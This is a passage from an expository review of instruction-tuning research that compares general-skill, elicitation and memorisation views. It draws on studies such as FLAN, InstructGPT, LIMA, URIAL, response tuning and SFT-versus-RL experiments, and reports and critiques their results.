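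The comparison with InstructGPT favours Tk-Instruct, which was trained on prompts in exactly the format of the test. T0's score on the same test shows how much this matters. T0 was also tuned from an 11-billion-parameter T5 and had done well on its own held-out tasks, but here it scored 32.3, barely above the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of its training prompts was too different. If so, T0's training generalised far better to new tasks than to new ways of describing them.

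A further experiment, on a three-billion-parameter model, supports this. A model trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompts contained only definitions. A model trained only on pairs of worked examples scored 22.4 on the same prompts, about the same as a model trained and tested with only a short task label. Training on definitions and examples together gave 42.1 on definitions alone and 49.0 on examples alone, close to the specialised models' scores. So one model can learn to use both kinds of instruction, but learning to use one doesn't teach it to use the other.

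The scaling results favour the general-skill view more clearly. Scores on held-out tasks kept rising as the number of training tasks grew to 757, by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64, an early sign of the later results with very small datasets such as LIMA. A wider variety of tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-Large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 scored by the larger T5-3B trained on 128 tasks.

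Google then merged most of the public collections into one, known as Flan 2022, with 1,836 tasks, and used it to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the training method mattered, mostly on a T5 with three billion parameters. After training on Flan 2022, that model scored 50.3% without worked examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The same base model scored 41.4% with the original FLAN data and 46.1% with an expanded version of T0's.

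Longpre and colleagues also tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of tasks, ranging from eight tasks to the full collection. Every selection included the same eight familiar tasks, which the team tracked alongside MMLU. Performance on the familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. MMLU scores kept improving up to the full collection for every size except T5-Small, the smallest. FLAN's idea about limited capacity may therefore have been right, but for models much smaller than eight billion parameters.

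The split between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is hard to explain if tuning only makes a model memorise its training data. The effect of reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, is also hard to explain this way. Removing them from training left the score on familiar tasks at 73.8% but lowered the MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%.

A sceptic could answer that a larger collection is more likely to contain something resembling the test. These models hadn't been tuned on MMLU, but they had been tuned on other multiple-choice questions, so this is a weaker hold-out than FLAN's. Still, no single source seems to explain the MMLU score, which never fell by more than 2.6 points from 47.3% when the team left out one source at a time. That isn't decisive, because several sources contain question answering.

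### InstructGPT and what people actually ask for

Researchers designed the tasks in all these tests, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used requests from OpenAI's customers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good responses, and the team tuned GPT-3 on these in a supervised stage with about 13,000 training prompts. The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model based on the contractors' rankings of responses. InstructGPT is the result of both stages.

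In the best-known finding, the contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model had gone through RLHF, so the supervised examples can't account for the whole result. The paper helps to separate the two effects by ranking the models, from worst to best, as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, the supervised model, and InstructGPT. Supervised examples therefore helped more than good prompting did, and RLHF improved the model further.

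At 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time, over GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time, and over the supervised model about 73% of the time. The last two figures suggest that the supervised model was slightly worse than GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but it ranked higher overall, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better.

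After one pass through the examples in the supervised stage, the model's loss on new examples began to rise, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes, because the extra training improved both its reward model scores and its human ratings. A model can therefore get worse at predicting the exact words of a good response while writing responses that people like more.

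The same paper contains the strongest early evidence against the view that instruction tuning teaches a skill that transfers everywhere. The team tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, a million from T0. On customers' requests, these models beat plain GPT-3 but were only about as good as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. They won 30% and 27% of comparisons against the supervised model. Classification and question answering make up much of these academic datasets but only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

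InstructGPT generalised in several ways. Contractors who had produced none of its training data also strongly preferred it to GPT-3. This shows that it hadn't merely learned one group's tastes, but it doesn't test new kinds of task. The test prompts came from customers whose requests weren't in the training data, but they were new prompts more than new tasks.

Results on code and in languages other than English give the general-skill view better support. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, and little of it was code. The model could still summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But these were informal trials that reported no success rate, the model had also been trained with RLHF, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. The ability to work with code came from pretraining, but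 the tendency to treat a request as something to carry out seems to have transferred from fine-tuning.

### Is there a single skill?

Tuned models that do well on new tasks may have many narrower skills rather than one general skill. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, identified a direction in models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that predicted whether a response would follow the instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a similar signal across more varied tasks and concluded that there was no universal mechanism.

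They studied three instruct models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion. Their nine tasks included writing a sentence with a set number of words, producing valid JSON (a data format), staying on a topic and writing in a formal register. For each task they gathered equal numbers of responses that did and didn't meet the requirement. They ran each prompt and response through the model and recorded the activations. Then they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations alone whether the response met the requirement.

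A general probe trained on all nine tasks was somewhat less accurate than specialist probes trained on one task each. If models had one internal signal for "requirement met", the general probe should do about as well. Averaged over the nine tasks, specialist accuracy was 75% for Gemma, 76% for Llama and 71% for Qwen, compared with 68%, 72% and 63% for the general probe. Guessing would give 50%. Specialist probes also did poorly on most tasks they weren't trained on, with exceptions among related tasks. The signals appeared in early layers for character counts and JSON, and in later layers for sentiment and topic.

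For the ablation, the researchers took the directions that one task's probe relied on, erased them from the activations for another task, and measured how far the second task's probe deteriorated:

$$d=\frac{a-a'}{a-0.5}$$

Here $a$ is the second probe's accuracy before the erasure, $a'$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $d$ is the drop. A probe that fell from 90% to 70% would have a drop of 0.5, having lost half its advantage over guessing. A shared mechanism should produce large drops between most pairs of tasks. Only a few pairs showed them, often in just one direction, and erasing what the general probe used lowered the accuracy of most specialist probes only slightly.

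A defender of the general-skill view can reply that the view is about what models can do, and that a general ability doesn't need a single mechanism. FLAN's gains on held-out tasks are real even if they come from recombining several narrower skills. This reply works, but it weakens the view, because if the skills are separate, transfer should depend on how closely a new task resembles the old ones. That would fit the evidence that T0 did poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions and that models trained on FLAN data did poorly on customers' requests.

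The method is also open to doubt because many of the responses came from other models or from existing text. The probes therefore measured whether a model's activations reflect that a text meets a requirement, not how the model writes one that does. This undermines Rocchetti and Ferrara's conclusion that models don't plan compliance in advance, which they infer from the probes being no better than chance just before the response began. Activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so if the same prompt can precede either a good or a bad response from elsewhere, they can hardly be used to predict which will follow.

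Likewise, the ablation tested whether erasing a signal damaged the probes, but not whether it stopped the model from following instructions. The general probe also scored well above chance, which suggests some overlap between tasks, and it did best on Llama, the largest of the three models. The researchers attribute Llama's clearer signals to better-organised separate skills, but the data can't show whether this is right because there was only one model of each size, all from different families.

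Other recent work points to something in between. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that six IFEval tasks shared an overall organisation, in which some components form a signal from the instruction and others pass it on and act on it, but many of the individual components differed. Restoring 2,000 neurons that mattered for one task usually brought the most recovery on that task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* traces differences in behaviour between prompts for the same task to how strongly the prompts activate certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This is evidence of sharing between wordings of one task, which is a narrower claim than sharing between tasks.

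Rocchetti and Ferrara also probed only instruct models, not the matching base models, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning created these separate skills or the base models already had them.

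## The view that instruction tuning brings out what pretraining has already taught

The best-known version of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, training a model to act as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a forum thread, a list of questions or a helpful answer, and according to the hypothesis, tuning trains it to write the helpful answer.

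If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The LIMA team tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant.

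The team tested LIMA on 300 other prompts, 230 from a second group of the paper's authors and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and picked the better one or declared a tie. LIMA won or tied against GPT-4 in 43% of cases, against Claude in 46%, against Google's Bard in 58% and against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. It also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which the team built by tuning the same base model on 52,000 examples.

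Counting ties as successes flatters LIMA, since GPT-4 still won 57% of the time. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because the two models differ mainly in their tuning data. Even so, it only shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones, not that more good examples would add nothing. In further experiments with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, more varied prompts and better responses improved the scores, while more examples of the same kind did little. (A later controlled comparison of datasets, covered in the section on newer base models, was less favourable to LIMA.)

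LIMA also handled requests unlike its training examples. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 responses to prompts whose format had no close match in the training set, and judged that 16 met the requirements, including nine that were excellent. In a random sample of 50 test prompts, 44 responses met the requirements. Of the 50 prompts, 43 had a related training example and the other seven were among the 20. The samples are small, and the general-skill view predicts the same result. To tell the two views apart, researchers needed to look at what the base model could do before tuning.

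### Which tokens change

One way to do that is to compare the two models token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model respond to a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked where the tuned model's choice ranked among the base model's predictions.

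Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens the tuned model produced were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that ranked lower mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" was the base model's first choice. The tuned and base models also differed less as a response went on. The pattern held for three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters. In two of those pairs, the tuned model had received only supervised fine-tuning.

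This is good evidence that much of the factual content comes from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that tuning does little, because the base model was given a response that the tuned model had already started. Once a response begins with "Thank you for asking! The", an ordinary text predictor will probably continue with an answer. The measurement does not capture how hard it was to produce that opening.

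Training that changes only a few of a model's tokens can still teach it more than style. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the others to change, and how, could be very complicated. Reinforcement learning can also leave most tokens unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tracked a mathematics model through reinforcement learning and found that the changes were increasingly concentrated in a small set of tokens.

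### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If pretraining has already taught the ability, a good prompt might bring it out without any tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful assistant and gives three worked examples in a polished, list-heavy style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

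URIAL raised the average score of the base model Llama 2 7B from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33, compared with 4.47 for Meta's chat version. For Mistral 7B, the prompted base model beat the developer's instruct model by 4.63 to 4.44, and for Llama 2 70B by 4.74 to 4.67. The researchers still cautioned that tuning might be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents that act on a user's behalf.

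The apparent parity didn't hold for stronger models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran the same prompt on more base models and scored them on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. The scores below are out of 10.

| Model family | First question: URIAL | First question: instruct model | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: instruct model |
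|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first questions, prompting matched the instruct model only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in the original URIAL study. The scores on follow-up questions are much worse, partly because URIAL's three examples contain no follow-ups. Adding follow-ups to those examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second question from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the instruct model's 7.73.

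These gaps may partly reflect the instruct models' other training stages. For a closer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same sets of examples, ranging from three to 4,000, either in the prompt or as training data. With a few high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions. Tuning gained more from additional examples and was clearly better on follow-up questions, where prompting with examples made the model perform worse than it did with none.

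Part of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no worked examples, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on first questions, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. So a base model's most likely continuation is often a reasonable answer even without worked examples, which supports the elicitation view. The tuned model did well under almost any settings, so tuning makes good answers much more dependable when tokens are sampled at random.

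Prompting seems to be a poorer substitute for instruction tuning in languages other than English and in small models. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that URIAL prompting helped base models in every language tested but remained behind instruction tuning, especially outside English. Small models also lost more quality with URIAL than with instruction tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also altered URIAL's three examples to see which parts mattered. Mistral's score hardly changed when they kept only the answers (6.94), but it fell to 5.90 when they kept only the questions. It fell to 4.13 when they paired each question with an answer from an unrelated category. Seeing what good answers look like apparently helps a base model more than seeing how answers relate to questions.

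### Training on responses without instructions

The same idea works in training. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA's examples with an empty string and tuned two base models on the responses alone, using the usual loss. In this method, which they call response tuning, nothing in the training links a request to its answer. If tuning had to teach that link, the resulting models should write fluent responses that don't answer the request.

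On AlpacaEval, with the correction for length, the response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. The results for OLMo 7B were nearly identical, at 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is a useful check because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta could rule that out for Llama. Some responses could have revealed the question by restating it, but fewer than 10% did, and rewriting the data to remove the restatements made almost no difference.

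Base models may therefore be able to match responses to instructions but give every assistant-style response a low probability. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to its correct response than to a good response to a different instruction. For Llama 2 7B, the base model did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned model for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning made good responses likely enough for the model to write them, but it didn't improve the matching. The test is easy, though, because a response about tiramisu shares many words with a request for tiramisu.

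*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found the same effect in four other base models and with three datasets. Human evaluators rated 90% of the responses from response-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B as acceptable, and 84% for the two-billion-parameter version. When the training responses included refusals, but not the dangerous requests that had prompted them, the models learned to refuse many unsafe requests and still answered most harmless ones that looked similar. They must have relied on what they learned in pretraining to tell the two apart.

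Instruction-tuned models met detailed requirements more often than response-tuned ones. On InFoBench, the checklist test, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. Gemma 2 9B met 79% and 74%, respectively. One prompt asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned Llama put the keywords before each question and separated them with commas, while the instruction-tuned version followed the format exactly. Seeing instructions during training seems to teach models to pay closer attention to them, which the general-skill view would predict but a strict version of the elicitation view would not.

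### Training on a single narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model what a good answer looks like. Hewitt and colleagues removed that guidance too. They trained models on instructions and responses from one narrow task and tested them on general requests. The figures are win rates against a model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
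| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. The model trained on maths used the style of its training data for similar questions, but on others it often kept only the ending, four hash signs and a number. The model trained on chess was the exception. It answered nearly everything with a list of moves, possibly because almost all its training responses began in one of a few ways.

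These results count against the memorisation view, since models that merely copied their training data would have replied in verse or code. They also weaken the claim that a broad range of tasks is essential. But a win rate near 25% is far below parity, so broad data clearly helps.

Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result without any training. They multiplied Llama 2 7B's token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules and rescaled the result. One rule made the response more likely to end as it got longer, another discouraged repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 words throughout. For instance, it made "I" less likely because the base model often used it to begin a refusal. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules refers to the content of an instruction,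 so the base model must have supplied the connection between request and answer. However, the rules only brought the model to a basic standard, and some of the published sample answers are coherent but not very useful.

### Do tuned models solve anything new?

Most of this evidence comes from judges' opinions of open-ended answers. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instead compared the range of tasks that models could solve. They tuned 90 models from Llama 2 and Mistral bases, mostly on FLAN-style data, and tested them without worked examples. They included worked examples in the base models' prompts because those models have trouble with instructions alone.

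On Llama 2 13B, the tuned models' scores across tasks correlated significantly with the base model's. On six tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual problems unlike the tuning data, the tuned models never scored above chance where the prompted base model had failed. The researchers conclude that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do, although the tasks in the tuning data also affect the results.

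The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some tasks are harder than others for any language model. The scores of two models will therefore usually correlate even if one has learned something new. The BIG-bench result is more direct evidence, but failing to find a new ability in six tasks can't establish that pretraining sets a limit.

The study also gives some support to the general-skill view. In one experiment, the researchers tuned models to write worked examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's results showed that the tuned model had understood instructions for tasks outside its training. Tuning may therefore teach a model to understand new instructions without being given the examples a base model needs, but not to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

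### The evidence from benchmarks

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need two facts combined. If a few examples are enough, performance should level off quickly. Instead, it kept rising as a power law:

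$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by $2^{1/b}$. With $b=4$, for example, doubling the data would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. The rule can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. It also fitted instruction following less well than mathematics and coding.

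The researchers also used GPT-4o to help sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew.

This shows that tuning on more than a few examples can further improve a model's performance on a task. It is less clear whether the later gains are new abilities. Llama 3 8B reached 46.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after tuning on 1,000 problems. In An and colleagues' study, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% without tuning, with eight worked examples in its prompt. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that at least part of the rise came from abilities the base model already had.

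To test knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They wrote a direct question about each event and a harder, two-step question that needed a further fact. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder question asked who the artist's father was. They tested the base model and a version that had already been tuned on older two-step questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

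| Condition | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Tuned model: direct | Tuned model: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can add facts. Both models improved on the two-step questions, which were not part of the training on events. The direct questions were part of it, so high scores on them may reflect memorisation. The tuned model's lead is harder to interpret because that model was ahead before either one learned the events. Its advantage when the event was in the prompt may also come from using information better, which is compatible with the elicitation view.

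Raghavendra and colleagues also argued against a stricter claim than LIMA's. They took the hypothesis to be that models learn *all* their knowledge in pretraining, and that a few examples bring performance to its maximum. LIMA said "almost entirely" and claimed only that a small set of examples could tune a model sufficiently. A model could learn a hundred new facts after pretraining without contradicting LIMA's claim.

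### Why preferences and benchmarks disagreed

LIMA's evidence was mainly about which answers judges preferred, whereas the benchmarks counted correct answers. Raghavendra and colleagues showed how much these two measures can differ. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from a particular task. They then scored the models' answers for accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between them, using the instructions LIMA's judges had received.

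| Test | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. That model wrote like a chatbot, while the more accurate one produced the terse steps and hash signs of its training data. In a preference test, style can outweigh correctness unless the judge works out the answer. Models also learn style fastest from a small dataset. Someone who relies on preferences will therefore conclude that tuning is nearly complete after 1,000 examples, even though counting correct answers would show that the model still has a lot to learn.

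The judge was a language model, so people might not make the same mistake as often. In LIMA's test, though, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about as well as the crowd workers agreed with one another, and most of the prompts were open-ended requests with no answer to check. Preferences aren't always misleading, since the judge favoured the more accurate model on two-step questions.

### Restating the hypothesis as program length

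Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate.

They define a task as a range of possible inputs, with their probabilities, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems and a correct answer scores 1. A program's performance is its average score. The complexity of the task at a target performance is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the target. Without a language model, a program that solved 90% of word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic.

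Next, they let the program use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. The complexity of task $T$ at target $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the model. This measures how much information someone must add to the model to get the target performance. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many tasks that are complex on their own, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model.

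No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers tried programs that contained a prompt, a set of tuning examples, or a small set of extra weights. They measured the length of prompts and examples after compressing them with the model itself. A token with a probability of one half under the model takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter takes two. This is the same negative log probability as in the training loss, with logarithms to base 2, so examples to which the model already gives high probability add little to the length.

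Some of the programs were tiny. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% by themselves. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of that length may be overhead, since the code for the prompting methods takes up 3,704 bits before any examples. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on IFEval required slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

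The researchers then compared models at different points in training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining it reached 67.6%, but that took a program of about 5 million bits, roughly 600 kilobytes. Its best IFEval score took about 3 megabytes, and SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The paper's conclusion gives the requirement as less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits is slightly more than that.

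Pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training made it easier to achieve. But post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, and no program the researchers tried on the pretrained model matched the higher scores. Both models had seen training data for these two tests during post-training, which could explain some of the gain. The comparison covers every stage of post-training, so it can't show how much instruction tuning contributed.

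### What remains a matter of definition

The restatement resolves the apparent conflict between LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues, because complexity depends on the target score. Olmo 3 32B needs 4,358 bits to reach 72.2% on GSM8K and about 1.2 million to reach 78.4%. This is consistent with the view of LIMA's supporters that a little information achieves most of the performance, and with its critics' view that the last few points require far more. The restatement also makes prompting, small datasets and small weight changes comparable, since each is a way of writing a short program.

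Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how good the performance, before adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose a threshold. They also can't estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they can't measure how much information about the task the model contains.

Program length also ignores running time. A few lines of code that set up months of reinforcement learning would count as a short program, even if the model ended up solving problems it had never come close to solving before, which many people would call a new ability.

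Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model could already produce within a practical budget of sampling, search and computing. Training elicits an ability if it makes such behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within that budget. They count much of instruction following, formatting and style as elicitation.

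Whether training counts as eliciting an ability or creating it still depends on the sampling budget. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who draws 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of seeing a solution and may call later training elicitation. With only ten samples, the chance falls to 1%, and they may call the same training creation. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the model, the sampling method, the test and the budget, and they offer it as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it.

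Under their definition, instruction tuning could create an ability rather than only elicit one. If the examples came from a stronger model or a long search, the model may be learning to imitate solutions that it would practically never have produced before tuning.

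## The view that models memorise examples and need reinforcement learning to generalise

On the memorisation view, a model that imitates solutions in SFT usually learns the answers without the method behind them, and it needs reinforcement learning (RL) to handle situations its examples didn't cover. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same model both ways and then changed the rules of its tasks.

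### The card game and the navigation task

The model was Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters. In the card game, it received four playing cards and had to combine their numbers, using each once, into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. In training, it turned by compass direction, such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions, such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

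Chu and colleagues began with some SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. During RL, a program checked each answer, and the model could read the feedback and try again. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved or correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
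|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing the images instead of the rules gave a similar result. RL on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

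The harm from SFT is more striking than the benefit from RL, at least in the card game. RL added only three or four points under the new rule, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. The gain also depended on retries. RL improved the text version by six points with ten checking steps, but by only about half a point with one. The drop in navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to reflect a model still answering in compass directions more than a loss of navigating ability.

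RL also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek had successfully used RL on a different base model without SFT, so this requirement depends on the starting model. Too much SFT also caused failures, as RL couldn't restore a heavily overtrained checkpoint's performance under the new rule.

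### Why the two methods might differ

SFT raises the probability of responses taken from a dataset. RL instead maximises the expected reward of responses that the model writes itself:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training data $D$, $y$ is the model's response and $r$ is the reward.

Suppose the four cards are all sixes. Both 6+6+6+6 and 6×6−6−6 equal 24. If the training example uses the first formula, SFT makes "+" more likely after the first six. Probabilities must add up to one, so "×" becomes less likely, although it also leads to 24. SFT therefore penalises correct solutions that are missing from the data, as Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. RL would reward both formulas if the model tried both.

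But RL can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight fail, the numerator of every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chu and colleagues used a different algorithm, but their base model had the same basic problem.

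The crucial difference between SFT and RL may be where the responses come from, not the training algorithm. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested this for forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before, by building an SFT dataset whose correct answers stayed as close as possible to the original model's output probabilities. SFT on this dataset preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies a related idea. It keeps the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to turn outside examples into ones closer to what the model would write itself.

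Evidence from inside the models fits the memorisation view better. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns in a model's activations, during SFT and RL. SFT quickly introduced highly specialised features, while RL made smaller changes and largely kept the base model's features. Disabling a small set of features made the RL-trained model worse, and amplifying the same features in base models improved performance even on unfamiliar tasks. These results are causal evidence about how RL-trained models generalise, but they don't establish that SFT must produce specialised features regardless of the examples used.

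### Stopping SFT earlier

Chu and colleagues compared RL with the final checkpoint of a long SFT run. Jin and colleagues repeated both tasks, added a matrix problem, and tested checkpoints throughout training. They reproduced the original result, but always found an earlier SFT checkpoint that did better under the changed rules than the final RL model.

In the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule kept rising until checkpoint 140, which the researchers attribute to better arithmetic, then fell while accuracy under the old rule improved. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. The model then solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems, so it produced a useful mix of successes and failures.

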